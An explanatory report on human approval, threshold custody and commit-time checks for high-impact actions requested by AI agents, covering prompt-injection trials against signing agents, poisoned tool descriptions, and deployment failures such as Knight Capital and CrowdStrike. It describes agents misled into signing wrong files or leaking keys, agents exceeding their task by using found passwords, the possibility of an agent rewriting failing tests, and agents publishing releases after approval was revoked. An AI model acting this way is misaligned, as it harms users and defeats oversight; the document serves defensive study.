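# Human approval and threshold custody for high-impact actions requested by AI agents

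## How an agent's request becomes a lasting effect, and what can stop it

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let its output change other systems. An agent with the right access can release software to users, obtain the certificates that browsers rely on to identify websites, move a company's money, or destroy the cryptographic keys needed to read the company's stored data. A single request can do damage that is hard or impossible to undo if the receiving system treats it as authorised and carries it out.

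Organisations have long required a person, or sometimes two, to sign off on high-impact actions. They can control an agent's actions in similar ways: one person confirms the action, several people or services confirm it, or the necessary key exists only in pieces held by different parties. Each control acts at a point between the model's output and the effect, and fails if a request can bypass that point.

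### From model output to commit point

Suppose a company gives an agent access to its invoice inbox and a tool for paying suppliers. The company's application sends the model the user's instruction and a list of tools, each with a name and a description of its arguments. If a payment seems called for, the model outputs a structured request containing the tool's name, an account number and an amount, but no money has moved yet. *How tool use works*, by Claude's developer Anthropic, describes this arrangement as a contract. The model emits the request, other code runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation, where it can lead to another request.

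That other code is the first place where anyone can stop the payment. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting models to tools, recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call. Developers choose what form the control takes.

If the application lets the request through, it attaches a credential, often a token, which is a string of characters that identifies the calling program. The payment service checks the token and the caller's permission to make payments, then accepts the request. The money may not have moved yet, because the service may queue payments until the evening. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) defines the commit point as the last moment at which a system can withhold an effect. A check that passed in the morning may no longer hold when the queue empties, for instance because the manager who approved the payment has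 withdrawn the approval.

The commit point depends on the effect. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) places it where a change becomes durable or visible from outside. A file edit commits when it reaches the real workspace, and a message or payment commits when it goes out. Their software makes an agent's file changes on a shadow copy and keeps outgoing actions in an outbox until it has checked the task as a whole, because individually harmless steps can be harmful together. For example, an agent might read a log that contains a password, summarise the log, and post the summary to a colleague, and each step would look routine. A hold period also moves the commit point later, by adding a delay between acceptance and effect during which someone can cancel.

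Choosing where to check an agent's request involves a trade-off between how much context the check has and how hard it is to bypass. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) compares several positions. Software that coordinates the agent's work has the most context, since it can follow the task from step to step. But a check beside the model is useless if a program can call the tool by another route. A check inside the receiving service is much harder to avoid, but it often has to rely only on the credential holder's identity.

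### What a valid credential leaves out

A token shows which program is calling but, as Surapani and colleagues point out, not whether the operation fits the task, recipient or time window the user had in mind. Ordinary permissions are coarse in the same way, since a permission to read files does not record which files the task needed.

In their worked example, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a payment request planted by an outsider. The agent passes this request to a second agent that handles finance, but doesn't pass on the restriction that limited the task to reading. The finance agent's tool presents a valid credential and the payment goes through. The payment service can verify the caller but has no way to detect that a sentence in an email caused the call.

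The pattern is older than language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy told what he described as a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The company had a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so the staff gave it permission to write files there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the file, and the billing information was lost.

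Nobody had broken a rule, and Hardy could find no faulty line of code. He traced the trouble to the compiler's "authority stemming from two sources", the user who ran it and the staff who installed it. A request to open a file did not specify which authority applied. A confused deputy is a program, like this compiler, that someone leads to use its legitimate authority for something its owner did not want. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. If the user had supplied a capability for the debugging file and the staff had supplied a separate one for the statistics, the compiler could not have confused the two sources of authority.

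Agents often have more authority than the people who instruct them. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an employee who is not allowed to see salary data and asks for it from an agent that has access. Capabilities would help in principle, but Surapani and colleagues found no framework in the work they reviewed that applies them all the way from the user to the final tool.

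Planted text is a harder problem, and capabilities probably only limit the damage it can do. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can make a database treat a customer's input purely as data, but a model processes its instructions and the content it reads as one stream of text, with no enforced boundary between them. Training can make a model less likely to follow planted instructions, but David C would rather rely on fixed limits outside the model, and would not use a model at all where the remaining risk is intolerable.

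An agent can make a bad request without any outsider being involved. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's account of permission checks for its coding agent, describes ordinary model errors as the most common worry. The agent may go further than the user wanted, for example by using a password it found, or it may mistake a shared database for a test copy. Anthropic also considers the possibility that a model pursues a goal of its own.

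Sometimes the person makes the mistake, as when a clerk types the wrong account number and the agent pays it. Vague instructions fall between human and model error. Someone who asks an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a program's code) may mean only the copies on one laptop, while the agent deletes the shared ones. A check on whether the agent followed its instructions will catch planted text at least sometimes, but it will always pass the clerk's mistake. All of these requests look alike at the payment service, and each comes with the same valid token.

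### Keys, signatures and hardware security modules

Many high-impact systems require a digital signature, which is stronger than a token. The signer has a pair of linked numbers, keeps one (the secret key) private and publishes the other (the public key). Software combines the secret key with a message, such as a payment order, to compute the signature, and anyone with the public key can check it. A successful check shows that someone able to use the secret key signed exactly that order. If even one digit of the amount changes, the check fails. Phones run such checks before installing updates, and blockchains run them before moving funds.

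A signature still has the same limitation as a token. It shows that a particular key was used to sign a message, but not that anyone read the message or wanted it sent.

Anyone who copies a secret key can sign anything, anywhere, for as long as others trust that key. Organisations therefore often keep the key in a hardware security module (HSM), a device that uses it internally and does not release it. A program sends in an order and gets a signature back. This protects well against theft but much less against misuse, because a program with permission to request signatures can request one for a bad order. An agent that controls such a program can therefore get a bad order signed without ever having the key.

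Secret keys also decrypt data. If a company encrypts an archive and then destroys the only key, the archive is still on the disk but nobody can read it.

### Reversal, spread and detection

It is better to decide which actions to guard by asking separately whether anyone can reverse an effect, how far it spreads, and how soon someone notices it. People often merge these questions by treating "irreversible" and "dangerous" as synonyms.

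*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for restoring the exact state that existed before a change. Someone must have recorded that state in full, whoever made the change must be able to restore it without another person's help, and no outside party can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A log of what happened can meet the first requirement without meeting the others. Even with a good backup, restoring an old copy of a file can erase what a colleague has added since.

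Where restoration is impossible, compensation may be enough. For example, a supplier might return a mistaken payment a few days late and minus a fee, and the company might accept the difference. Disclosure cannot be fully reversed or compensated for, because deleting a published message does not make its readers forget it. Waghmare and Sufi also warn against using reversibility to measure severity, because an action can do serious harm before someone corrects it.

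Spread is the number of people, machines or records that one request reaches. A mistaken payment may be final, but it is only one payment. A developer may be able to withdraw the download of a faulty software release within minutes, but every copy that customers have installed keeps running. Destroying a key affects all the data the key protected, which could be one file or a whole company's backups.

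Time to detection gets the least attention of the three, but slow detection can make good answers on the other two useless. A fault keeps spreading until somebody finds it, and most means of reversal expire. A backup kept for thirty days is no use against a deletion discovered on the fortieth. Holding a payment for a day helps if someone reads the list of pending payments, and otherwise only makes the payment late. The loss of a key to an archive that nobody opens might go unnoticed until an auditor asks for a document.

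### Four levels of control

The lightest control is automatic execution under fixed rules. People write the limits in advance, and software runs any request that stays within them. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, distinguishes offering an agent a tool from authorising a particular call to it, which developers easily confuse. An agent may need a refund tool without needing permission to refund unlimited amounts to arbitrary accounts. The software can check each request against a list of permitted accounts and a maximum amount, and refuse any request that the rules do not cover or that causes an error in the check.

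The model must not be able to influence the rules. Planted text can change the account number in a request, but not the list the software checks it against, unless the model can also edit that list. Fixed rules still allow a wrong payment if it goes to an approved supplier and is below the ceiling.

Human approval means a named person must agree to a specific action before it runs. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, issued guidance on agents in May 2026 with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. According to CyberScoop, the guidance calls for human sign-off on high-impact actions and for system designers, not the agent, to decide which actions those are.

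Action binding ties an approval to one exact action, with its target, content and time limit, so that approval for one payment cannot be used for another. This is easy to get slightly wrong. Santos-Grueiro describes software that checks separately whether a live approval exists and whether the record is up to date. Suppose a manager approved version 7 of a document that is now at version 8. Another approval covered version 8, but someone withdrew it. Both checks can pass because the older approval is still live and version 8 is current, even though no live approval covers the change to version 8.

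Under multi-party approval, several separate people or services must agree, and software checks that they did. One careless or dishonest approver can no longer trigger the action alone, but compromised software still can. An approval is a record, such as a row in a database, and the software has access to a complete key or a fully empowered credential that it should use only after counting the approvals. Whoever controls the software can skip the count. Santos-Grueiro states that commit-time checking loses its guarantees if an attacker takes over the trusted components or finds a path around them, and the same must hold for any number of approvers.

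In threshold custody, separate parties each hold a key share, which is one piece of a secret key. Any *t* of the *n* designated parties form a quorum and can produce a signature together, but a smaller group cannot. Each party in the quorum computes part of the signature from its own share, so the whole key never exists in one place. An administrator who deletes the approval check still cannot produce the signature that the receiving system requires before it acts.

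IPTF, which publishes designs for institutions that use the Ethereum blockchain, gives the example of a bank with a 2-of-3 arrangement across its compliance, operations and treasury departments. Operations requests a transfer. A policy engine, the software that applies the bank's rules, checks the destination and amount and sends compliance an approval request. Two signing machines, each with one share, then produce the signature.

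This example also has the method's main weakness. If the signing machines sign whatever the policy engine forwards, whoever controls the engine can obtain a valid signature for a bad transfer, even though a quorum is required. IPTF acknowledges this and suggests adding offline approvals for large sums. The shares add independent judgement only if the parties that hold them examine the request themselves. Threshold custody can also stop only effects that depend on a key. A database administrator, for example, can delete a table of customers without signing anything.

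## An experiment with agents that can use a signing key but cannot read it

In *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (August 2026), Sambrook and Sovio tested whether keeping a key in a hardware keystore, such as an HSM, a smart card or the security chip in many computers, makes it safe to let an agent sign with it. They found that it does not. With the key in its keystore and every other check switched off, planted instructions led agents to sign the wrong document in 18 of 108 trials, which never happened when the checks were on.

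### Theft and misuse

Attackers could misuse a signing key without stealing it well before AI agents. In 2012 Adobe learned of two malicious programs that carried apparently valid Adobe signatures. One of them, according to Adobe's *Security Advisory* (2012), extracts password data from Windows. Adobe kept the signing key in an HSM, and its investigators confirmed that nobody had extracted it. According to the company's explanation, reproduced in *Adobe certification revocation for October 4th* (Esler, 2012), the attackers had apparently broken into a build server, a machine that prepares software for release, and used it to request signatures in the same way as for genuine Adobe products.

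The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) bulletin *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* (Cooper, Feldman and Witte, 2018) lists theft of a signing key and signing of unauthorised code as separate threats. Stopping a thief means getting everyone to stop trusting the key. If an attacker misuses a key without stealing it, the owner can end the attacker's access by disconnecting the compromised machine, but the bad signatures remain in circulation. Adobe, for example, had to revoke its certificate for everything signed after 10 July 2012 and issue newly signed updates of its own affected products. To prevent misuse, Cooper and colleagues recommend that the signer check that each developer has authority to request a signature, and they add that two or more trusted parties may need to approve the request.

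### Five layers in front of the key

Sambrook and Sovio put control software between the agent and the keystore. Their running example is a coding agent that makes a signed commit, which is a recorded change to a project's code. In one version, the operator has already reviewed an exact patch and wants the agent only to apply and commit it. In the other, the operator asks the agent to find and fix a bug, so the patch does not exist until the agent writes it.

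The operator registers the agent and the keystore in advance, along with a list of what the agent may do. An unregistered program cannot open a session.

The second layer is the session, which belongs to one conversation. It stores the user's exact request before the agent reads the repository, so text planted in the code cannot change what the user asked for. It also has an expiry time and a signature limit, set to five minutes and 15 signatures in the experiments. Sambrook and Sovio attacked this layer directly, without a language model. They tried replaying old handshakes, tampering with the session token, changing the stored request and signing past the limit, and all 80 attempts failed.

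In the third layer, fixed rules check that the operation is on the agent's permitted list and within its limit. They can also check the document by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file that changes if the file changes. Before the agent reads anything from outside, the operator registers the hash of the approved patch through a tool that the agent cannot call. When the agent later requests a signature, the control software hashes the file it received and refuses to sign if the two hashes differ. The comparison takes less than a millisecond. The software keeps only one registered hash at a time, so an old approval cannot cover a later document.

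The bug-fixing version has no hash to register. Its requests go to the fourth layer, where a second language model checks whether the pending operation matches the user's stored request. The patch version also goes through this layer as an extra check. If the model finds a mismatch, the control software refuses the request. A person must decide if the model's verdict is uncertain, if the agent has fetched a web page during the session, or if nobody registered a hash. The model's check alone was unreliable in the tests, and none of Sambrook and Sovio's guarantees depend on it.

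The keystore, the fifth layer, signs and returns only the signature. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing* (Sambrook, 2026), a poster on the same project, says the architecture eliminates key theft and makes detecting it unnecessary.

### The trials

For the main experiment, Sambrook and Sovio adapted AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which agents meet planted instructions while doing ordinary work. The planted text posed as a message from the user and asked the agent to do something else first. Three of the four attacker goals involved signing a file the user had not asked for, and the fourth was to read out the secret key. Combined with three legitimate tasks, these gave 12 scenarios. Three publicly available models (gpt-oss-120b, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash) ran each scenario four times without the checks and four times with them, for 144 trials in each condition. The researchers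 told the models to follow all instructions because they wanted to measure the control software, not the models' own resistance.

The experiment also included attacks through tool descriptions, the text that explains to a model what each tool does. Someone who controls a tool server can hide instructions in these descriptions, even if the document the agent reads contains none.

| Attack | Successes without the checks | Successes with the checks | What blocked it |
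|---|---|---|---|
| Key theft | 8 of 36 | 0 of 36 | No key file to read |
| Wrong document, hash registered | 18 of 108 | 0 of 108 | Hash mismatch |
| Planted text in an inbox, nothing registered | 15 of 48 | 0 of 48 | A person had to approve |
| Poisoned tool description, hash registered | 17 of 27 | 0 of 27 | Hash mismatch |
| Poisoned tool description, nothing registered | 56 of 60 | 0 of 60 | A person had to approve |

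The study's headline result, a fall from 18.1% to 0% with an upper 95% confidence bound of 2.6%, averages the first two rows, which make different comparisons. For key theft, the unprotected agent had access to an ordinary file containing the key and the protected one did not, so the drop to zero comes from moving the key into the keystore. For the wrong-document attacks, the key was in the keystore both times and only the checks changed. The 18 wrong-document attacks that succeeded are the study's best evidence on its main question, because they show that agents can misuse a key they cannot read by signing the wrong files.

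The zeros are not very surprising, because a key file that does not exist cannot leak and a substituted document will not match the registered hash. The trials therefore show mainly that the software works as designed. The confidence bound is probably also too optimistic as a guide to new situations, because it treats the 144 trials as independent. They are 36 combinations of model and scenario, each run four times at a setting that makes a model's answers nearly repeatable.

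Without the checks, the results depended heavily on the model. Qwen2.5-72B signed a substituted document in 11 of 24 trials and never gave up the key. DeepSeek-V4-Flash signed one in 1 of 24 trials but gave up the key in 6 of 12. A fourth model, Minimax-M27, followed the planted instructions once in 48 trials. Sambrook and Sovio left it out of the total because it refused so often that they could not tell what the checks contributed. Results for the same model name also differed between hosting services. The overall rate for gpt-oss-120b was 14.6% in this experiment and 21.7% in an earlier run on another service.

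Better proof of the caller's identity does not solve the problem either. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 2,000 artificial requests, adding one kind of check at a time. Cryptographic checks on credentials and on the machine running the request caught eight requests that had passed every other rule. They made no difference to prompt injection, where 96 of 206 requests (46.6%) got through both before and after. No live model took part, so that rate reflects how the researchers built the requests and does not estimate how often real attacks succeed. The lack of change is more informative than the rate, because a misled agent still has a genuine credential and so passes these checks.

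### When the document does not exist yet

Registering a hash works only if someone knows the content in advance. The operator who asks for a bug fix doesn't know it, and neither does the user who tells an agent to process an inbox and sign whatever needs signing. In these cases, the control software sends a person every request that the judge has not already refused.

Nobody was there to answer in the attack trials, so each request timed out, and the software treated the timeout as a refusal. The zeros in these rows therefore show that the software reliably stopped and requested approval. The trials did not test whether a person, especially one tired from answering many such requests, would have noticed the wrong document.

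Sambrook and Sovio compare their system with a much simpler one that uses a hardware key and requires a person to approve every signature. They concede that for work with no registered hash, the two systems require human approval almost equally often. Their system's advantage is in the patch version, where nobody has to approve anything at the moment of signing. Someone must still review the patch before registering its hash, but that review happens before the agent has read anything that could mislead it, and the reviewer can take as long as the patch needs.

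A middle course may be possible for actions whose destination is known but whose content is not. Ali and colleagues also built a gateway that lets an agent send things only to destinations named in the user's request or listed in the organisation's directory, and that permits deletions and similar actions only if the request mentions them. They replayed AgentDojo's attacks through it, again without a live model. The gateway blocked 523 of 588 harmful goals and left 91 of 97 legitimate tasks unaffected. It missed attacks that sent harmful content to a permitted destination, such as a phishing link to a real colleague.

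A hash has the opposite weakness, because it identifies the content but not the destination. *ZeroGate* (2026) describes a gate for agents that write files to cloud storage. It treats the destination and the content as separate things to check, since an approved location can receive the wrong document. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) treats the same bytes sent to a different code repository as a different action. A patch that is harmless in a test project might disable a login check elsewhere. The registered approval should therefore cover the repository as well as the patch, and the receiving system may still need to recheck it at release.

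Action binding matters just as much when a person approves on the spot. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes that the approver's phone or computer sign a record of the action, including the service it goes to and a one-time code. An agent misled by planted text could still request a harmful action, which the approver would have to spot. Ganesan has not built the full system or tested it with users.

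### Harmless work and delay

A system that refused everything would also score zero on attacks, so Sambrook and Sovio ran four harmless signing tasks on the three models, with and without the checks, for a total of 24 runs. The models attempted 20 and completed all of them. The other four were email tasks that gpt-oss-120b did not try to sign even without the checks, so the checks did not cause those failures.

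The figure of 20 out of 20 pools both conditions, and only ten of those runs provide evidence about the checks. By the study's statistical method, ten successes in ten runs are compatible with a true completion rate as low as about 72%. In the inbox task, which had no registered hash, the test program approved the request automatically, whereas a real operator might have been unavailable or might have refused a legitimate request.

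The delay for a single signature was small. With software that imitates a hardware keystore, a request took about 10 milliseconds without the model judge and just over a second with it. With a physical security chip, a request took about 350 milliseconds without the judge and about 1.4 seconds with it.

When 20 agents asked for signatures at once, the fixed rules and the imitation keystore took 168 milliseconds on average. Adding the judge raised this to almost 24 seconds, because a single copy of the model handled the requests one after another. With the physical chip and no judge, 67 of 100 requests failed at that load because the chip was so slow that sessions expired before the agents had finished. These results seem to support Sambrook and Sovio's recommendation to use their design for occasional, valuable signatures, such as those on code commits, and not for services that sign constantly.

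### Limits of the test

The experiment used only twelve scenarios, and the researchers wrote the attacker goals themselves. The whole set of experiments cost $3.79 in model fees, so they could have afforded a larger one. NIST has found in tests of agent hijacking that success rates can rise sharply when testers design attacks for a particular model instead of reusing old ones. Such attacks would probably raise the numbers in the unprotected column. They would not get a different document past the hash comparison, but they might find a way to avoid the comparison.

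The unprotected rates do not predict how often a current agent would sign the wrong thing, because the models were told to obey everything they read and some newer models resist planted instructions much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports a 2.0% success rate for attackers after 15 attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, in a test by the security firm Gray Swan. Even that rate would be worrying for an agent that signs software releases, though the two tests differ too much for a direct comparison.

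The attacks targeted text files, although the running example is a code commit. The prototype has a tool for commits, but it signs only the state of the files and the commit message. Because it leaves out the timestamps and the reference to the previous commit, Git, the standard program for managing code changes, could not verify the result without further development. The attack trials used the imitation keystore, which does not protect against physical tampering. Sambrook and Sovio ran their integration tests on the physical chip and expect the same security results on the chip, since the checks do not depend on the device.

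Sambrook and Sovio show how to connect Git directly to the keystore so that a human developer can sign commits with a hardware key, but they warn that this connection skips the first four layers. If an agent can run commands on the same machine and the connection uses the agent's own key, an ordinary commit command produces a valid signature without a hash check or a request for human approval. Sambrook and Sovio therefore require separate keys for people and agents, and would keep the direct connection off any machine an agent can reach. Ghosh (2026), in *Proof-Gated Signing*, sets a similar condition for cryptocurrency wallets. The protection fails if the agent holds the key and can bypass the program that guards it.

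## Production deployment

The signed commits in Sambrook and Sovio's experiment affect nobody until someone deploys them. Deployment puts a new version of software into production, the live system that customers use. If a release fails, engineers can usually reinstall the old version, so they often regard deployment as the safest of the high-impact actions. But two of the costliest software failures on record each began with a single release, and in one of them removing the new code increased the damage.

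### From code change to live system

A release pipeline usually starts in a repository, which stores a project's code and its history. A developer or an agent proposes a change on a separate branch. Automated tests run, a scanner looks for known security weaknesses, and a reviewer compares the new code with the old. The change then merges into the protected branch from which the organisation builds its releases. A build server turns the code into an artifact, such as an installable package. A release service installs the artifact in production, often after first installing it on staging, a rehearsal copy of the live system.

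In many companies, merging code starts the build and release with no further human decision, so a reviewer who thinks they are approving only a code change is also approving a deployment.

Rollback returns software to an earlier version, but it does not undo everything the newer version did while it ran. For example, if a new version of a shop's software combines customers' first and last names into one field and deletes the two old fields, the previous version can no longer find anyone's name. Restoring last night's backup would bring the fields back but lose today's orders.

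Effects outside the company's own systems are even harder to reverse. If the new version emailed every customer a wrong bill, rollback only prevents more wrong bills from going out. If a release contained a password by mistake, anyone who copied it can use it until the owner replaces it. A library that other companies build into their products stays in those products after its publisher withdraws it. SLSA's *Source* requirements, part of an industry framework for securing software production, compare removing a version from a repository's history to deleting a published package. The effect on everyone downstream is almost impossible to estimate, and copies may survive in backups and on developers' machines.

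Rolling back a deployment can also bring back old faults. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, 2026) describes an agent that tries to end an outage with a rollback, which may reintroduce security holes that the newer version had fixed.

### Knight Capital and CrowdStrike

Knight Capital was a US brokerage that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. According to the US markets regulator's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013), Knight updated its order-routing software in late July 2012 so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the code that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and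 never retested the rest of the function.

A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. When the market opened on 1 August, flagged orders that reached the eighth server started Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market because its check for when to stop no longer worked. Knight made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders, and lost over $460 million.

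While the orders were still going out, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Incoming orders still used the flag with its new meaning, but in the old code the flag activated Power Peg, so those servers started running it too.

Knight had also installed the software a few servers at a time over several days. This gave little protection, because the orders that would expose the fault did not arrive until the exchange's programme began. An internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error before trading opened that morning, but nobody had set them up as alerts or acted on them. No software stopped trading when an internal account passed its $2 million limit.

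CrowdStrike's failure spread faster and further. The company sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, where an error can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024 it sent out new detection rules. One rule examined the twenty-first item in a list, but the program on customers' machines supplied only twenty. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the program tried to read past the end of the list, which crashed Windows.

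The release had passed CrowdStrike's checks. The validation software compared the rule with a written definition that called for 21 items, but it should have used what the program actually supplied. Earlier rules of the same type had accepted any value for the last item, so the program had never needed to read it. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) cites those earlier successes, trust in the validator, and a stress test in March as the reasons for releasing the update.

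CrowdStrike withdrew the rules after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the update had affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than one percent of the total. Withdrawal protected machines that had not yet received the file but did not repair those that had already crashed. GeekWire reported that the published remedy was to start each machine in a restricted mode and delete the file. It took ten days for about 99% of the affected product's Windows installations to come back online. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights. It expected to lose $380 million in revenue and spend another $170 million on passengers' expenses and crews, according to a regulatory filing reported by Fortune (2024).

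Neither the Knight release nor the CrowdStrike release involved an AI agent. Both show how far the effects of one accepted request can spread when the software that carries it out has no independent limit, but they call for different controls. As the SEC notes, a colleague who compared the eight servers could have found Knight's mistake. A person asked to approve CrowdStrike's file probably would not have noticed the twenty-first item.

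### Review by people who did not write the change

The oldest control on releases is the rule that nobody may approve their own change. SLSA is stricter at the highest of its four source levels, where two trusted people must agree to every change to a protected branch, either as author and reviewer or as two separate reviewers.

The approval applies only to the final revision, so any edit made during review must also be reviewed. It also applies to only one context, such as a particular repository and branch, so moving approved code elsewhere requires a new review. Reviewers must be able to see clearly what accepting the change would do. Together, these conditions bind an approval to an exact change, much as Sambrook and Sovio's registered hash does, but with people judging the content.

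SLSA defines a trusted person as a human, so a change that an agent submits under its own identity needs two human reviewers. If the agent works through a developer's account, however, the repository records the developer as the author, and one colleague's approval is enough. That colleague may be the only person who has read the code. An organisation that wants two human readers should therefore give agents their own accounts.

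SLSA lets an organisation permanently exempt a "trusted robot" from review if no one person can influence the robot's identity or code. Examples include programs that move code between repositories and Dependabot, which updates the outside components a project uses. A general coding agent fits this exemption badly, because text planted in a bug report can change the agent's behaviour without changing its code.

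### Signed evidence instead of the agent's word

Reviewers and release services need to know whether the tests passed, and the agent's own report is poor evidence. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes that an agent should have no power to deploy. The agent instead collects signed statements from independent services and submits them to a program, called a hub, that decides whether to deploy.

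In the worked example, an agent that has finished a feature declares to the hub that it intends to put the feature into production. The hub returns a random identifier for the request and a list of three required statements, one each from the testing service, the code-review system and the security scanner. Each service signs its findings together with its own name, the request's identifier and an expiry time. For instance, the testing service signs a statement that the tests passed and exercised 94.2% of the code.

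The hub checks each signature against a public key that it already holds. It then confirms that every statement carries the right identifier, that none has expired and that none is missing. Only then does it apply the deployment rule:

- the tests passed and covered at least 80% of the code;
- at least two reviewers approved, and no review comment remains unresolved;
- the scan found no weakness rated critical or high.

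If every condition holds, the hub deploys the software or gives the agent a narrow, signed permission to do so. Otherwise it refuses. The agent cannot forge a passing test result because it does not have the testing service's key, and it cannot reuse an old result because the identifier would not match.

The signed fields of the example's test statement include the request's identifier but no hash of the code or the artifact. The hub and all three services must therefore agree by some other means on which version the identifier refers to. Otherwise, the testing service could examine one build while the hub releases another. A real system would need to close this gap, and adding the artifact's hash to every statement would do so with little overhead.

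Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that a correctly signed statement can still be false. CrowdStrike's validator could have signed its approval of the faulty rules, and the hub would have accepted it. The evidence also loses its independence if the agent can edit the tests. If the agent deletes a failing test or rewrites it to expect the wrong answer, the result will be worthless but still carry an authentic signature.

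### Staged rollout and automatic rollback

Tests and reviewers will miss some faults, so a staged rollout limits how many users a fault can reach before someone notices. The release service first installs the new version on a small group of machines, called a canary. It waits while monitoring software collects crash reports and error rates, then moves on to larger groups, called rings. If the measurements get worse, the service stops the rollout and reinstalls the previous version without waiting for a person.

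Before the outage, CrowdStrike released new versions of its main program in stages, beginning with its own staff. It did not do this for detection rules, which it treated as configuration data and needed to send out quickly. After the outage, it added canary testing, successive rings, a waiting period after each promotion, and controls that let customers choose when and where to install the rules. A canary containing 1% of the 8.5 million affected devices would still have crashed 85,000 of them, but the other 99% would not have crashed if monitoring had stopped the release there.

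Staging is probably a better control than human approval for updates to detection rules. These rules respond to new attacks, so customers stay exposed for every hour an update waits for approval, whereas a crash during staging shows up within minutes.

Staged deployment works much less well for faults that cause no visible problems during the waiting period. A backdoor planted by an attacker produces no errors. Code that runs only on the last day of the month may look healthy for four weeks, and Knight finished its staged deployment before the orders that triggered its fault arrived. Automatic rollback needs a previous version that still works with current data and requests. Knight did not have one when its staff removed the new code. An organisation can test this in advance by running the old version against data that the new one has written.

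### When an approval disappears before the release

An agent may read an approval, spend an hour preparing a release, and publish it after the approver has changed their mind. The code has not changed, and every test result is still valid. Santos-Grueiro calls the remedy commit-time authorization, which requires the service making the change to confirm, at the moment it acts, that there is a complete and current justification for that exact effect.

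A justification has five parts. The deployment examples here are illustrations.

| Part | What must be true at the commit point | Deployment example |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | A live approval covers the exact effect | The release owner approved build 42 for production and has not withdrawn the approval |
| Premises | The facts behind the approval still hold | Production still runs build 41 |
| Dependencies | Required earlier steps have finished | The database backup is complete |
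| Binding | The request matches the approved target, operation and content | The build's hash and the server group are the approved ones |
| Eligibility | The route that led to the request is still permitted | Nobody has cancelled the agent's task |

A single justification must satisfy all five conditions. When different justifications can satisfy different conditions, an approval for version 7 of a document can pass for version 8. Santos-Grueiro prevents this by having each service sign its part of the justification together with that justification's identifier. If one complete justification fails, another can still authorize the action. For example, if two managers independently approved build 42 and one withdraws, the release can go ahead on the other's approval.

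Suppose the owner approves build 42, and the agent reads the approval and prepares the release. The owner then learns of a problem and revokes the approval, but the agent doesn't know this and asks the release service to publish. A service that checks only the resource compares the build's hash, the target and the version now in production, finds all three as expected, and publishes. Under commit-time authorization, the service also looks up the approval, finds it revoked and refuses.

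Checking the approval and releasing the change must be a single indivisible operation. Otherwise, the owner could revoke the approval after the check but before the release. This is simple when one system stores both the approval and the production record, since it can lock them together. When separate services store them, the approval service in Santos-Grueiro's design issues a reservation, which is a short-lived, single-use permission for the exact effect. The release service uses up the reservation as it makes the change. However, a reservation can outlast the approval behind it. If a reservation lasts ten seconds and the owner revokes the approval just after it is issued, the release may still go out. Preventing this would require reservations that the owner can cancel, or closer coordination between the two services.

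Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories about approval faults, all since fixed, in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In twelve cases the product did something that the approval had never covered. In the other five the approval still applied after the facts behind it had changed, as when OpenClaw ran a script that someone had rewritten after a user approved it. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so the collection does not show how common such faults are across the industry. Jenkins, a widely used program for running release pipelines, once had a related fault that allowed a script to run again after an administrator had revoked its approval.

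### The OpenHands trials

Santos-Grueiro tested the idea on OpenHands, an open-source system for coding agents. Agents fixed two historical bugs in the Requests software library. They edited the code, ran the tests, created a commit and published it. A release service outside the agents' reach controlled separate approvals for production and staging. Each of five models did both tasks twice under each of four conditions, for 80 runs.

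Three of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, finished the work reliably. In one condition, the owner silently revoked the production approval after the agent had read it, and the service checked only the state of the code. All twelve changes with revoked approvals went into production. In the protected condition, the service also checked the approval in the same Git transaction that published the code. No changes with revoked approvals went into production, and the service still allowed all twelve releases with intact approvals.

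The difference between twelve and zero follows from the design, because a service that never checks approvals cannot reject a revoked one. The agents' behaviour is more informative. None of the three models checked the current status before first trying to publish, although the release instructions named a command for doing so. Every published fix passed its tests, including the unauthorised ones, so a score based only on working code would have counted the unauthorised runs as successes.

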